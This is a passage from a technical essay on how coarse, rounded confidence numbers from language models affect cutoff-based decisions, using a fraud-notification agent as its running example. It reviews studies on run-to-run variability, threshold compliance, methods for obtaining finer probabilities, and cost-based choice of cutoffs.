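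Real cases are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 200 suppliers have the same pattern of evidence and an underlying level of 92. Rounding raises the expected number of opposite verdicts among them from 25 to 96. If their underlying level is 95 instead, rounding lowers the expected number from 100 to 38. In this model, rounding increases the total number of opposite verdicts only when more cases lie near the effective cutoff than near the written one.

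A large cluster of stated 95s is weak evidence that the company's verdicts are unstable. The underlying levels could be anywhere from 92.5 to 97.5, and only cases near the lower edge are likely to get a different verdict when asked again. However, many verdicts will change together if the company moves its cutoff past 95.

### One estimate, two possible numbers

Verdicts can also change when the underlying estimate stays the same. Suppose the agent's token probabilities for one supplier are 60 percent for "90" and 40 percent for "95", and only 95 passes the cutoff. At temperature 1, two runs will reach different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. If the token probabilities were 90 and 10 percent, that would fall to 18 percent. If the cutoff were 90, both answers would pass and the verdicts would always agree.

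Such a split could be an imprecise way of expressing 92. Because 92 is two fifths of the way from 90 to 95, an agent that chose between those two numbers in proportion to their closeness would write "95" in 40 percent of runs. Unlike rounding to the nearest value, this behaviour adds disagreement even when cases are spread evenly. With no noise in the estimate, it creates a zone of 5/3 points, or about 1.7. With 2 points of noise, it widens the zone from 2.3 to about 2.8 points. A model that wrote finer numbers might also alternate between them, say between 91 and 93, but both would usually fall on the same side of the cutoff.

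Temperature zero would remove this kind of disagreement if the text before the number were always identical, but small differences in computation can still occur. Kim and Kang had to score one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, one input at a time because its token scores changed with padding, the filler that software adds to shorter inputs so that it can process several together. Such differences are usually tiny, but they could change which number the model gives when two are almost equally likely.

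### Steady numbers and unsteady verdicts

Away from the effective cutoff, rounding hides small changes. For a supplier at 85 with noise of 2 points, an agent that writes whole numbers gives the same number in about 14 percent of pairs of runs, compared with about 64 percent for an agent that rounds to the nearest five. Neither agent's verdict changes at a cutoff of 95, so the rounding removes only harmless variation.

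At 90, rounding again raises the share of identical pairs from 14 to 64 percent, but it also raises the rate at which verdicts disagree from about 1 to 19 percent, because the changes that remain are large enough to cross the cutoff. An engineer who reruns the agent a few times and keeps seeing "90" could easily and wrongly conclude that the verdict won't change.

With only a few reruns, an unstable case can look stable. A case that passes in 90 percent of runs will pass five out of five 59 percent of the time, but 50 out of 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, used 50 trials per question, while most earlier work had used five or fewer.

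### How much stated probabilities vary between runs

The 2-point noise in the example is realistic for some models and tasks but far too low for others. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports how much a model's numeric rating of its own answer varied over repeated requests. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, the standard deviation within a question averaged 0.021, or about 2 points if 1 means certainty. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it averaged 0.127, or nearly 13 points.

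With noise of 13 points, rounding hardly matters. A supplier at 92 would have a disagreement rate of about 48 percent without rounding and 50 percent with it. The zone would be more than 14 points wide in either case. An engineer who found this much variation would gain little from finer numbers alone.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) tests how models revise probabilities given new information and includes a repeat test on 20 pairs of items. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, the two stated values differed by an average of 9.6, 7.7 and 2.3 points in three model configurations. Asking for several estimates in one reply did not reliably reduce these differences, which became 7.7, 9.5 and 2.0 points. The researchers considered values from their locally run models too noisy to interpret item by item and relied on averages over 240 pairs.

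If somebody picks a cutoff at random between 0 and 100, the percent chance that it falls between two stated values for the same case equals the distance between them in points. A mean difference of 9.6 points therefore implies a disagreement rate of 9.6 percent, averaged over all possible cutoffs. If the noise is normal, a mean difference of 9.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and a mean difference of 2.3 corresponds to about 2.0, the figure in the example. The disagreement rate at a particular cutoff could be much higher or lower, depending on how many cases lie nearby.

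An average can't show whether the changes come in whole steps. A mean difference of 2.3 points could come from a five-point change in 46 percent of repeats and no change in the rest, or from a change of two or three points nearly every time. The first pattern would leave most verdicts unchanged but occasionally reverse one, even when the cutoff was several points from the supplier's usual number.

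When the models that cluster most change their answer to a repeated case, the change is likely to be five percentage points or more. In Dai and Wang's test at temperature 1, only 11.9 percent of GPT-5.2's answers were not multiples of five. Even if these exceptions never coincided in two runs, both answers would be multiples of five in 76 percent of pairs, and any change in those pairs would be a multiple of five too. This is inferred from single answers, which don't show how often the number changes.

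In other settings, a model's answer seems to change rarely. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 models through 258 cognitive science experiments, repeating every trial ten times on the models' default settings. Some experiments asked for judgments with no objective answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Each model's repeated responses were so "sharply peaked" that the researchers had to ask the models to write out a distribution of answers to compare their variability with people's. Judgments of blame are closer to the company's task than exam questions are. But the experiments used many response formats, and a sharp peak on a rounded scale can hide an estimate that moves by a couple of points.

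An agent can also reverse its answer between runs. If the company asks for an answer and a confidence, one run might produce "fraud, 95 percent" and the next "no fraud, 90 percent". The probability of fraud has then dropped from 95 to 10 percent, which is too large a change to come from rounding.

### Repeat tests of automated judges

Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, is useful for comparison because its probabilities are finely graded. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had Jev judge whether written answers met grading criteria, with a cutoff of 0.5, and repeated the test five times. On the RiceChem set of answers, Jev changed its verdict at least once for 2.9 or 3.3 percent of answer-criterion pairs, depending on the question format.

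Those figures overstate how often two runs disagree. When one of five verdicts on a case differs from the other four, two runs chosen at random disagree 40 percent of the time. When two of the five differ from the other three, they disagree 60 percent of the time. So if 2.9 percent of cases get mixed verdicts over five runs, two runs disagree on about 1.2 to 1.7 percent of cases.

Every verdict change was on a pair whose average probability was within 0.1 of the cutoff, as the simple model predicts. Jev's verdicts hardly ever changed, but its probabilities nearly always did. In one format, only 4.2 percent of RiceChem pairs got identical probabilities in all five runs. An agent that rounds can show the opposite pattern, with steady probabilities and unsteady verdicts.

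Luna, a language model in the same study, judged 82 pairs twice and changed its judgment on 11 of them (13.4 percent). A language model's verdicts can therefore change often enough to matter to a company that acts on a single run. This was a spot check on different material from Jev's, so it does not establish that Luna is ten times less stable than Jev.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also tested Jev and found that its verdict changed in none of 96 repeated requests. In a larger test, Jev chose the better of two responses, then chose again with the same responses in the opposite order. It changed its choice on 95 of 1,850 pairs, or about 5 percent, but its confidence was 0.9 or more on only three of those 95.

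In that test the verdict switched at about 50 percent, so a confidence of 90 percent was far from the cutoff. The company's cutoff is 90 or 95 percent, so a case at 90 percent could still be reversed. The cases most likely to switch are those that a judge with the usual cutoff of 50 percent would treat as settled.

### The same case in different words

In practice, two runs rarely have identical inputs. The company may reword its instructions, or the accounting software may export the same payments in a different layout. In a related test, Kim and Kang gave five open models a correct answer to rate and changed only how it was written. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of the answer than for another accepted form.

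That is a shift of more than 11 points, over twice the distance between neighbouring multiples of five. It came entirely from questions where the two forms differed, and it averaged 15.2 points on those questions. The standard form matched the way the model wrote its own correct answer in 77 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent for the alternative. Familiar wording seems to raise the stated number even when the meaning is the same. If this carries over to payment records, the fraud probability a model states for a supplier could depend partly on whether the supplier's invoices look like the ones in the model's training text.

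The models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, about half the effect of changing the form. In 46 percent of these comparisons both answers got the same number, as one would expect if rounding hid modest differences. Kim and Kang always used the most likely token, so their results measure sensitivity to wording without random variation between runs. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so a larger agent that reasons may react differently.

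Rewording the question, like rewording the case, can change a model's stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asked for a "probability", a "confidence" or a "certainty" on scales that ended at 1, 10 or 100. Stated confidence was not very robust to these changes, although it was more consistent in larger models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a number from 0 to 100 with five verbal labels and with a choice between answering and passing. Stated confidence varied so much with the format that the study rejects treating it as a stable property of the model.

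Averages can change much less than individual answers, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, rephrasing the percentage question moved the average gaps between stated confidence and the other measures by less than 10 points in four of five models. Even with a stable average, a 5-point shift in individual answers can move all the cases at a focal value across the cutoff.

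In Li and colleagues' tests of Jev, a paraphrase of the instructions changed the verdict on 4 of 48 examples, while no verdicts changed in 96 exact repeats. Four changes are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they suggest that an engineer who only repeats the same prompt will underestimate how often verdicts change in use.

### Models that apply the cutoff themselves

So far the company's software has compared the number with the cutoff. The company could instead leave the decision to the agent by telling it to notify only if it is at least 90 percent sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (four models, each at three stages of post-training). The prompt told the model to abstain (decline to answer) if its probability of being correct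 was below a stated cutoff. It also gave the score for abstaining, so that following the cutoff was the best strategy.

The models did not abstain more often as the cutoff rose, though they would have if they had followed the rule. The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which they abstained.

| Prompt | No cutoff stated | Cutoff 50% | Cutoff 75% | Cutoff 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
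| Rule alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule, plus a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Raising the cutoff from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points under the rule alone and by 0.8 points with the extra line. Adding the line at a cutoff of 75 percent raised abstention by about 71 points. Rewording the rule also had a large effect, with two paraphrases producing abstention rates of 35 and 10 percent at the same cutoff.

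Some individual decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate. A model that declines a question at a cutoff of 50 percent should also decline it at 90 percent. Under the rule alone, decisions broke this pattern at least once across five cutoffs for an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and for 40 percent in one version of a model.

One possible explanation is that the models had no usable estimate to compare with the cutoff. Moon tested this by showing a model its own earlier answer, stating the probability that the answer was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the cutoff. The measure is strict, since a model that switched gradually around the right cutoffs might score only 0.22. Some of the models' decisions also depended considerably on their own assessment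 of the answer, even though the prompt stated the probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182.

Larger models did somewhat better at this comparison (0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.31 for Phi-4), but this helped them little with real questions. With the extra line in the prompt, raising the cutoff from 50 to 90 percent increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

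These results may be too pessimistic for the company's agent. Moon tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, and cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the cutoff rose. Kumaran and colleagues found the same in GPT-4o and three other models, though the weight of the cutoff relative to confidence varied widely between models. In GPT-4o, one extra point of confidence offset a 1.8-point rise in the cutoff, while in Gemma 3 27B it offset a rise of only 0.66 points. DeepSeek came closest to weighting the two equally, at 1.05 points.

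Wording mattered there too. To find a prompt that Gemma would respond to, the researchers tried 20 paraphrases at a cutoff of 100 percent, and only 13 produced abstention rates above 80 percent. So a company may change the number of notices more by rewording a sentence in the agent's instructions than by changing the cutoff.

### Does naming 90 percent change the number?

The company might keep the comparison in software but mention the cutoff in the agent's instructions, for instance because the instructions include the full notification policy. Having "90" in the prompt could then change how often the agent writes "90". No published study appears to have measured this directly. Moon collected stated confidence without naming a cutoff, and says that naming one could shift a model's beliefs, which the experiment could not rule out.

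Anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, gives some reason to expect a pull towards 90. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for several human biases, and anchoring was the only one that consistently shifted their answers in the same direction as it shifts people's. Longer reasoning did not reduce it. Anchoring was slightly weaker on all five test items when the models were told to restate every number in the prompt, but with so few items the difference could be due to chance.

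Under an "at least 90" rule, a pull towards 90 could only add notices, because a supplier that moved from 85 to 90 would start to pass, while one that moved from 95 to 90 would still pass. Under an "above 90" rule, the same pull could only remove notices.

The number might also move away from 90. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would abstain even after accounting for its token probabilities, although stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. If an agent's number partly reflects its inclination to act, then telling it the cutoff might lower the number to 85 in cases it leans against reporting and raise it to 95 in cases it leans towards reporting. Fewer suppliers would then be exactly at the cutoff, but the stated probability would only restate the agent's decision.

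Token probabilities are at most suggestive evidence that the cutoff instruction would change a written estimate. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence under that instruction already reflected the cutoff. But they calculated this confidence from the probabilities of the available replies, one of which was to abstain, so anything that made abstaining more likely left less probability for the answers.

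To find out whether the agent copies the cutoff from its prompt, the company would have to run it on the same past cases with no cutoff in the prompt, with a cutoff of 90, and with another round number such as 80. Counting the 90s under one prompt wouldn't be enough, because a copied 90 looks the same as an ordinary one. Jhang had the same problem. If the agent normally wrote "90" for 36 percent of suppliers, about 380 cases under each prompt would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 46 percent.

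## Getting finer numbers from the model

An engineer could try to settle the argument over a 90 or 92 percent cutoff by making the agent's numbers finer. Adding a random decimal to every answer would do that, but the extra digits help the company only if they separate fraudulent suppliers from innocent ones.

### A test for the extra digits

In the invented test on 1,000 past suppliers, the agent wrote "90" for 70 of them, and 45 of those were frauds. Suppose a method gives each of the 70 a different number. If the new digits carry information about fraud, the 35 suppliers with the highest numbers should include more frauds than the 22 or 23 that random digits would put there on average, which is the same 64 percent as in the whole group. With only 35 suppliers in each half, the fraud rates would have to differ by about 23 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

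Researchers more often report the AUROC over all cases. It counts a tie as half, so random tie-breaking leaves it unchanged on average. Let τ be the share of fraud–innocent pairs with tied numbers, and *a* the share of those pairs that the new digits put in the right order. If the method changes nothing else,

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \tau\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A small gain in AUROC can make a large difference at the cutoff. The 45 frauds and 25 innocent suppliers at 90 form 1,125 pairs, or 1.25 percent of the 90,000 pairs in the test. Ordering these suppliers perfectly would raise AUROC by only 0.006, but it would let the company report all 45 frauds and none of the 25 innocent suppliers.

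Other scores overstate the value of random digits. The stepwise version of AUARC penalises ties, so it usually improves when software breaks them at random.

### Weighting digits by token probability

Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the written number with an average over the digits that the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_1(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_2(d).$$

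*P*₁ gives the probabilities for the tens digit and *P*₂ those for the units digit. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The tens contribute 63 + 24 = 87 and the units contribute 3, so the result is 90.0, although the most likely written answer is 95.

The method raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630 on the SST-2 film reviews, and from 11 or 12 to between 1,466 and 2,227 on the other three tasks. It needs only one reply and takes no more compute than asking for a stated confidence.

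Weighting the digits also reduced the share of film reviews that the software had to reject to reach 98 percent accuracy, from 39.7 to 28.1 percent. But breaking ties between labels at random would do about as well, with about 26 percent rejected. A single wrong label can shift such figures by almost six percentage points, so the comparison doesn't show whether weighting the digits is better or worse than breaking ties at random.

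The stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but some of that gain could come from splitting ties. The AUROC is stronger evidence of new information, and it rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 on average over the four tasks. Asking the model for its two best guesses, with a probability for each, gave the highest AUROC in the comparison, 0.689. Five values made up 93 percent of the confidences from that prompt, so a method can rank cases better without giving finer numbers.

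The formula also treats the two digits as independent, although a provider normally returns the units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote. This can cause large errors near a multiple of ten. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write "90" or "85" for the supplier with the changed bank details. The correct average is 87.5, and the tens digits contribute 85 in either case. The units digit is always 0 after a 9 and always 5 after an 8, so the formula gives 85 if the agent writes "90" and 90 if it writes "85". With a cutoff of 90, the agent therefore sends the notice when it writes "85" but not when it writes "90".

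Merdjanovska and her co-authors consider the shortcut reasonable because the tens digit mostly determines the result. The weighted and written numbers had an average rank correlation of 0.89, so such reversals are probably uncommon overall, but a company whose cutoff is 90 should still worry about them. An exact average would require the model to compute the units digit separately for each plausible tens digit.

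This problem doesn't arise with models that write "90" as a single token, because the engineer can average over whole numbers. In the earlier example of suppliers A and B, the agent's most likely answer was "90" for both. Averaging over the three listed numbers gives 88.5 for A and 91.7 for B, which are on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### Token probabilities that are nearly all or nothing

Even token probabilities may not give an engineer a graded score. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, had three models judge whether an AI agent's past conversations supported the notes it was about to save, and compared the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens. For 84 to 99 percent of Gemma 4 31B's scores, the less likely answer was not among the 100 most likely tokens, so they could not measure its probability.

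The researchers then recovered the exact probabilities for 120 of Gemma's judgments. The median probability of the less likely answer was about one in ten billion. Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B gave scores so close to 0 or 1 that the researchers could not tune a cutoff for either model, so they accepted a note when "yes" was more likely than "no". With such scores, cutoffs of 60 and 95 percent would produce nearly the same verdicts.

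Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores varied finely enough to tune a cutoff, but only on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1. Only 2 of 400 notes had log-odds between −1 and 1 (probabilities of 27 to 73 percent). At a cutoff of 50 percent, Qwen accepted 96 to 99 percent of the unsupported notes. Tuning the cutoff lowered this to 77 to 85 percent, depending on how the model checked the notes, so its judgments were still poor.

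Many of the fine digits were also noise. When Liu and Zhao scored the same inputs twice with Qwen, the log-odds changed by a median of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. A change of that size would move a probability of 90 percent up to 92–94 percent or down to 85–88 percent. Asking Qwen to check four additional true statements lowered its median log-odds by 7.7, even though the note and evidence were the same.

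These scores come from yes-or-no answers. The model's probabilities for the digits of a written number can be more spread out, as with the 630 values on SST-2. An engineer should check how either kind of score is distributed before relying on it.

### Averaging repeated answers

If token probabilities aren't available, the engineer can ask the same question many times and average the stated values. This works because the estimates vary between runs. In the earlier model of rounding, with noise of 2 points, the agent writes "95" for a supplier at 92 in about 40 percent of runs and "90" in most of the others, so the average over many runs is very close to 92. For a supplier at 91, the average is about 90.9. If the noise were only half a point, the agent would write "90" for the supplier at 91 almost every time, and the average would stay near 90 however many runs the engineer made.

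An average of 20 runs would still have a standard error of about half a point, so its second decimal would be meaningless. Averaging would make verdicts steadier, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 suppliers spread evenly from 80 to 100, two single runs gave opposite verdicts on about 113 suppliers, while two 20-run averages would do so on about 30.

Beyazit and colleagues tested 20-run averages on their 11 pooled datasets, apparently with Claude 3 Sonnet. Averaging raised the number of distinct values from 15 to 2,291 and improved the operational granularity of recall from 0.451 to 0.018. It also improved the ranking of cases, raising the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, from 0.73 to 0.78.

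Counting votes across the same 20 calls worked less well. When the researchers took the share of runs that gave the more common label, the area stayed at 0.73 and recall granularity worsened to 0.552. The votes produced 97 distinct values, more than the maximum of 21 for 20 complete runs, probably because some runs failed and changed the denominator.

Fewer runs may give part of the benefit. In tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues, averaging four stated values instead of using one raised AUROC from 0.661 to 0.678 but took four times the compute. But averaging cannot fix overconfidence. If an agent writes 90 or 95 for suppliers with a 70 percent chance of being frauds, its average will still be between 90 and 95.

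### Adding noise

The easiest way to get thousands of distinct values is to add a random amount to each stated probability. Beyazit and colleagues keep this amount small enough that no case ends up above one with a higher stated value. If an agent uses 90 and 95 but nothing between them, its 90s are spread between 90 and 95.

On the pooled data, this method produced 18,673 distinct values with one call per case. The researchers write that it outperformed the plain prompt, but their table gives it an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the plain prompt. That difference is within the margin of error, as one would expect if the extra digits were random.

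With a cutoff of 92, the company would then send notices for about 42 of the 70 suppliers at 90. About 27 of those 42, still 64 percent, would be frauds. If the software drew new noise on every run, two runs would disagree about any given one of the 70 suppliers 48 percent of the time, even if the agent wrote "90" every time. Deriving the noise from the supplier's account number would make the verdicts repeatable, but whether the company reported a supplier would then depend partly on that number.

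Beyazit and colleagues also have a supervised version, which learns from cases with known outcomes. It calculates

$$\hat{y} = \text{sig}\!\left(\frac{z}{w} + f(s)\right),$$

where *s* is the stated probability, *f* is a correction learned by a small neural network, *z* is random noise, *w* controls the amount of noise, and sig is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The network might learn that an agent's 80s are frauds more often than its 85s and reverse their order. But it sees only the stated number, not the payment records, so two suppliers at 90 still differ only by chance. This version produced 20,596 distinct values and an area of 0.74.

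Adding a second stated probability from another run at temperature 1, which can contain new information about the case, raised the area to 0.79. This matches the 20-run average with a tenth of the calls, but the margin of error, 0.05, is too wide to tell which method is better. On the 11 datasets individually, the supervised versions had no clear advantage over random noise. Five of those datasets had as few as 250 cases, and a company may have fewer confirmed frauds than that to learn from.

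### Changing the prompt

A more detailed prompt can make a model write more varied numbers. Beyazit and colleagues gave Qwen three increasingly specific prompts. The first asked directly for a probability. The second told the model to extract numerical features from the case and combine them. The third told it to combine them with a formula, using weights it chose by estimating each feature's importance.

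| Prompt | Distinct values | Recall granularity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | 28 | 0.188 | 0.79 |
| Features, then probability | 89 | 0.117 | 0.75 |
| Features combined by a weighted formula | 179 | 0.050 | 0.66 |

The numbers became finer but less informative. Arithmetic can produce fine digits from coarse judgments. Suppose the agent scores the changed bank details at 0.9 with a weight of 0.5, the payments just under the limit at 0.8 with a weight of 0.3, and the wording of the invoices at 0.7 with a weight of 0.2. The total is 0.83. All six inputs are round, and the 3 in the result comes from multiplication. A weighted sum also ignores anything the model noticed but did not list as a feature. The researchers think further trial and error might preserve performance, but they found the effect of extra detail hard to predict.

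Simpler changes barely increased the number of distinct values. The team tried asking for scores from 0 to 100 instead of decimals, combining a coarse score with a fine one, requesting 20 scores in one reply, and showing the model 20 examples of high-precision scores. Asking for the label first and the confidence in a second call produced only 15 or 16 distinct values.

The most obvious way to get finer numbers is to tell the model to avoid round ones. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested this instruction as one of 37 changes to a plain forecasting prompt, using four models and 100 questions about events in late 2024. With the instruction, the average Brier score was 0.011 worse than with the plain prompt. The paper gives an adjusted p-value of 0.774, but it seems to correct for multiple comparisons twice. The reported test statistic implies a p-value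 of about 0.04 before any correction and about 0.25 after one. The test therefore gives a weak hint that the instruction makes forecasts less accurate, and no sign that it improves them.

This test was very unlikely to detect a benefit from finer digits. Rounding calibrated probabilities to the nearest five percentage points raises the Brier score by about 0.0002, while the standard error of the measured difference was about 0.005. The result still counts against the instruction, because any harm would be far larger than the rounding loss it was meant to remove. Brier scores also can't show whether the models used more values.

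### A scale from 0 to 20

A coarser scale sometimes works better than a finer one. Dai and Wang asked seven models for their confidence on five scales, which ran from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They scored each scale with meta-d′, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They calculated the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence above a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95. They converted both shares to z-scores (positions on a standard normal curve) and subtracted the z-score for wrong answers from the one for right answers. If 84 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones are above the threshold, meta-d′ is about 1. A score of 0 means that confidence is unrelated to correctness.

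All seven models scored highest on the scale from 0 to 20 and lowest on the scale from 0 to 5. Switching from the usual 0-to-100 scale to the 0-to-20 scale raised scores by between 2 percent, for Llama 4 Scout (1.52 to 1.55), and 10 percent, for Qwen3-30B (1.22 to 1.34). It also reduced calibration error, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 21 numbers from 0 to 20 correspond exactly to the 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, which the models already favoured, so the gain cannot come from having more values to choose from. More likely, the models' old habits have less influence on which of the new numerals they choose. The share of token probability on multiples of five fell from 92.4 to 67.3 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 94.1 to 69.8 percent for Qwen3-235B.

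Those shares are still nearly three times what an even spread would give. On the new scale, the multiples of five stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. If a model's answers clustered at 15 and 20, the gap around the company's cutoff could be wider than before.

The measure also uses a fixed threshold, so it can change when a focal value moves across it, even if the ranking of cases hardly changes. AUROC would be a better check. The results are suspiciously regular, like the accuracy figures in the same paper. For GPT-5.2, the gain in a related score, meta-d′ divided by a measure of task performance, was exactly 0.03 at three temperatures and with three versions of the prompt.

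If the improvement is real, getting it takes almost no extra work. But it would not settle the managers' argument, because 18 on the new scale means 90 percent and 19 means 95 percent, so no whole number means 92 percent.

### Rating the alternatives as well

Asking about competing explanations can separate two cases that have the same stated probability. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest that a model which knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. It may then also accept claims that contradict the first one. Their method, DiNCo, has the model generate alternative claims, rate each in a separate request, and divide its confidence in the original claim by the total:

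$$f_{\text{new}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_c w_c f(c)\right)}.$$

Here *f*(*c*₀) is the confidence in the original claim and *f*(*c*) is the confidence in an alternative. The weight *w*꜀ is small if the alternative repeats another alternative or does not contradict the original. The weights come from a separate language model that detects agreement and contradiction between sentences.

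Suppose the agent gives fraud a 90 percent probability for each of two suppliers. For the first, it also gives 60 percent to an honest change of bank and 30 percent to a clerical mix-up. With full weights, the total is 180 percent, so the new fraud score is 90 divided by 180, or 50 percent. For the second, it gives each alternative 5 percent, so the total is 100 percent and the score stays at 90 percent. The new scores differ because of the agent's answers about the suppliers, not because of a random number.

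The full method averages this score with the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. The researchers used ten calls per question, five for each part. Starting from Qwen3-8B's token probabilities on 1,000 trivia questions, the method raised the share of answer pairs with different scores from 67.0 to 99.8 percent. It also raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879, so it improved the ranking as well as splitting ties. Dividing by the total without adding the repeated runs gave an AUROC of 0.853. Removing the weights from the full method gave 0.810, below the original 0.817, because the method then counted overlapping alternatives more than once.

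More sampling alone did not remove the ties. With 100 runs, agreement between answers gave different scores to 83.2 percent of pairs.

DiNCo did much worse when it had to use written numbers because token probabilities were unavailable. On hard factual questions, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement between repeated runs with the same number of calls. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.697, compared with 0.748. DiNCo had lower calibration error for both models, so its scores were closer to the right size on average, but they were worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. A company that has only written numbers would have little reason to choose DiNCo over repeated runs.

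### Training on scoring rules

A developer could instead train the model with a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, that gives the highest expected reward for stating the true probability. This favours 92 over 90 when 92 is right, but the incentive is tiny. If a supplier has a 92 percent chance of being a fraud, writing "90" instead of "92" worsens the expected score by 0.0004. In a single case, "92" scores better by 0.0036 if the supplier is a fraud and worse by 0.0364 if it is innocent. The average advantage of "92" would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,900 independent outcomes at that level.

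The logarithmic score has the same problem. It gives "92" a larger expected advantage, 0.0024, but scores also vary more from case to case, and the same calculation requires about 3,200 outcomes. Training on either score should correct large errors, such as stating 95 when 75 is right, long before it teaches a model to distinguish 92 from 90. This fits the earlier finding that rewarding accurate confidence moved many answers from one common value to another.

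Beyazit and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could teach models to state more varied probabilities, but they did not try this. A developer who did would need to apply the same test as for added noise.

### The methods compared

The table shows each method's result next to its starting point. The rows use different models and tasks, so the sizes of their gains are hard to compare. "PR area" is the area under the precision-recall curve.

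| Method | Calls per case | What it needs | Distinct values | Separation of true from false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits weighted by token probability | 1 | Token probabilities | 8 to 630 on SST-2 | AUROC 0.661 to 0.670 over four tasks |
| Average of stated values | 20 | Answers that vary between runs | 15 to 2,291 | PR area 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Random noise | 1 | Nothing | 15 to 18,673 | PR area 0.73 to 0.72 |
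| Noise with learned correction | 1 | Known outcomes | 15 to 20,596 | PR area 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Noise with learned correction, two answers | 2 | Known outcomes | 15 to 20,607 | PR area 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Weighted formula in the prompt | 1 | A longer prompt | 28 to 179 | AUROC 0.79 to 0.66 |
| Scale from 0 to 20 | 1 | Nothing | At most 21 | meta-d′ 2 to 10 percent higher |
| Instruction to avoid round numbers | 1 | Nothing | Unknown | Brier score 0.011 worse, possibly by chance |
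| DiNCo with token probabilities | 10 | Token probabilities and a second model | Pairs that differ: 67.0% to 99.8% | AUROC 0.817 to 0.879 |
| DiNCo with written numbers, GPT-4.1 | 10 | A second model | Unknown | AUROC 0.605, against 0.750 for agreement between runs |
| Training on a scoring rule | 1 | Retraining and known outcomes | Unknown | Better calibration, effect on fine digits unknown |

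## Setting a cutoff when reports stay coarse

The company may have no practical way to get finer numbers, and asking for more decimals can make the ranking of cases worse. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) requested confidences with three decimals, and this happened in all six combinations of model and dataset they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.936 to 0.580, less than random numbers would score on that test. The company can still choose a decision rule that limits the damage from coarse numbers.

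### The cutoff as a ratio of harms

Let *p* be the probability that a supplier is a fraud, *C*ₐ the harm of a wrong action (a notice about an innocent supplier) and *C*ᵢ the harm of wrong inaction (a missed fraud). Sending the notice has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*ₐ, and not sending it has an expected harm of *pC*ᵢ. The company should send it when the first is no larger than the second, which gives

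$$p \ge \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_i}.$$

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two harms. The company's cutoff of 90 percent means that a false notice is 9 times as bad as a missed fraud, and a cutoff of 95 percent means that it is 19 times as bad.

The formula assigns no harm to correct decisions. If every notice also takes staff time worth *f*, the numerator becomes *C*ₐ + *f*. With harms of 9 and 1, staff time worth a fifth of a missed fraud raises the cutoff from 90 to 92 percent, which excludes every supplier with a reported probability of 90 percent.

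### Are cutoffs too vague for rounding to matter?

Nobody at the company knows the exact ratio of harms, so one could argue that a probability rounded to the nearest five points is as precise as the cutoff it has to meet.

| Cutoff | Implied ratio of harms | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | |
| 85% | 5.7 | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 9 | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1 times |

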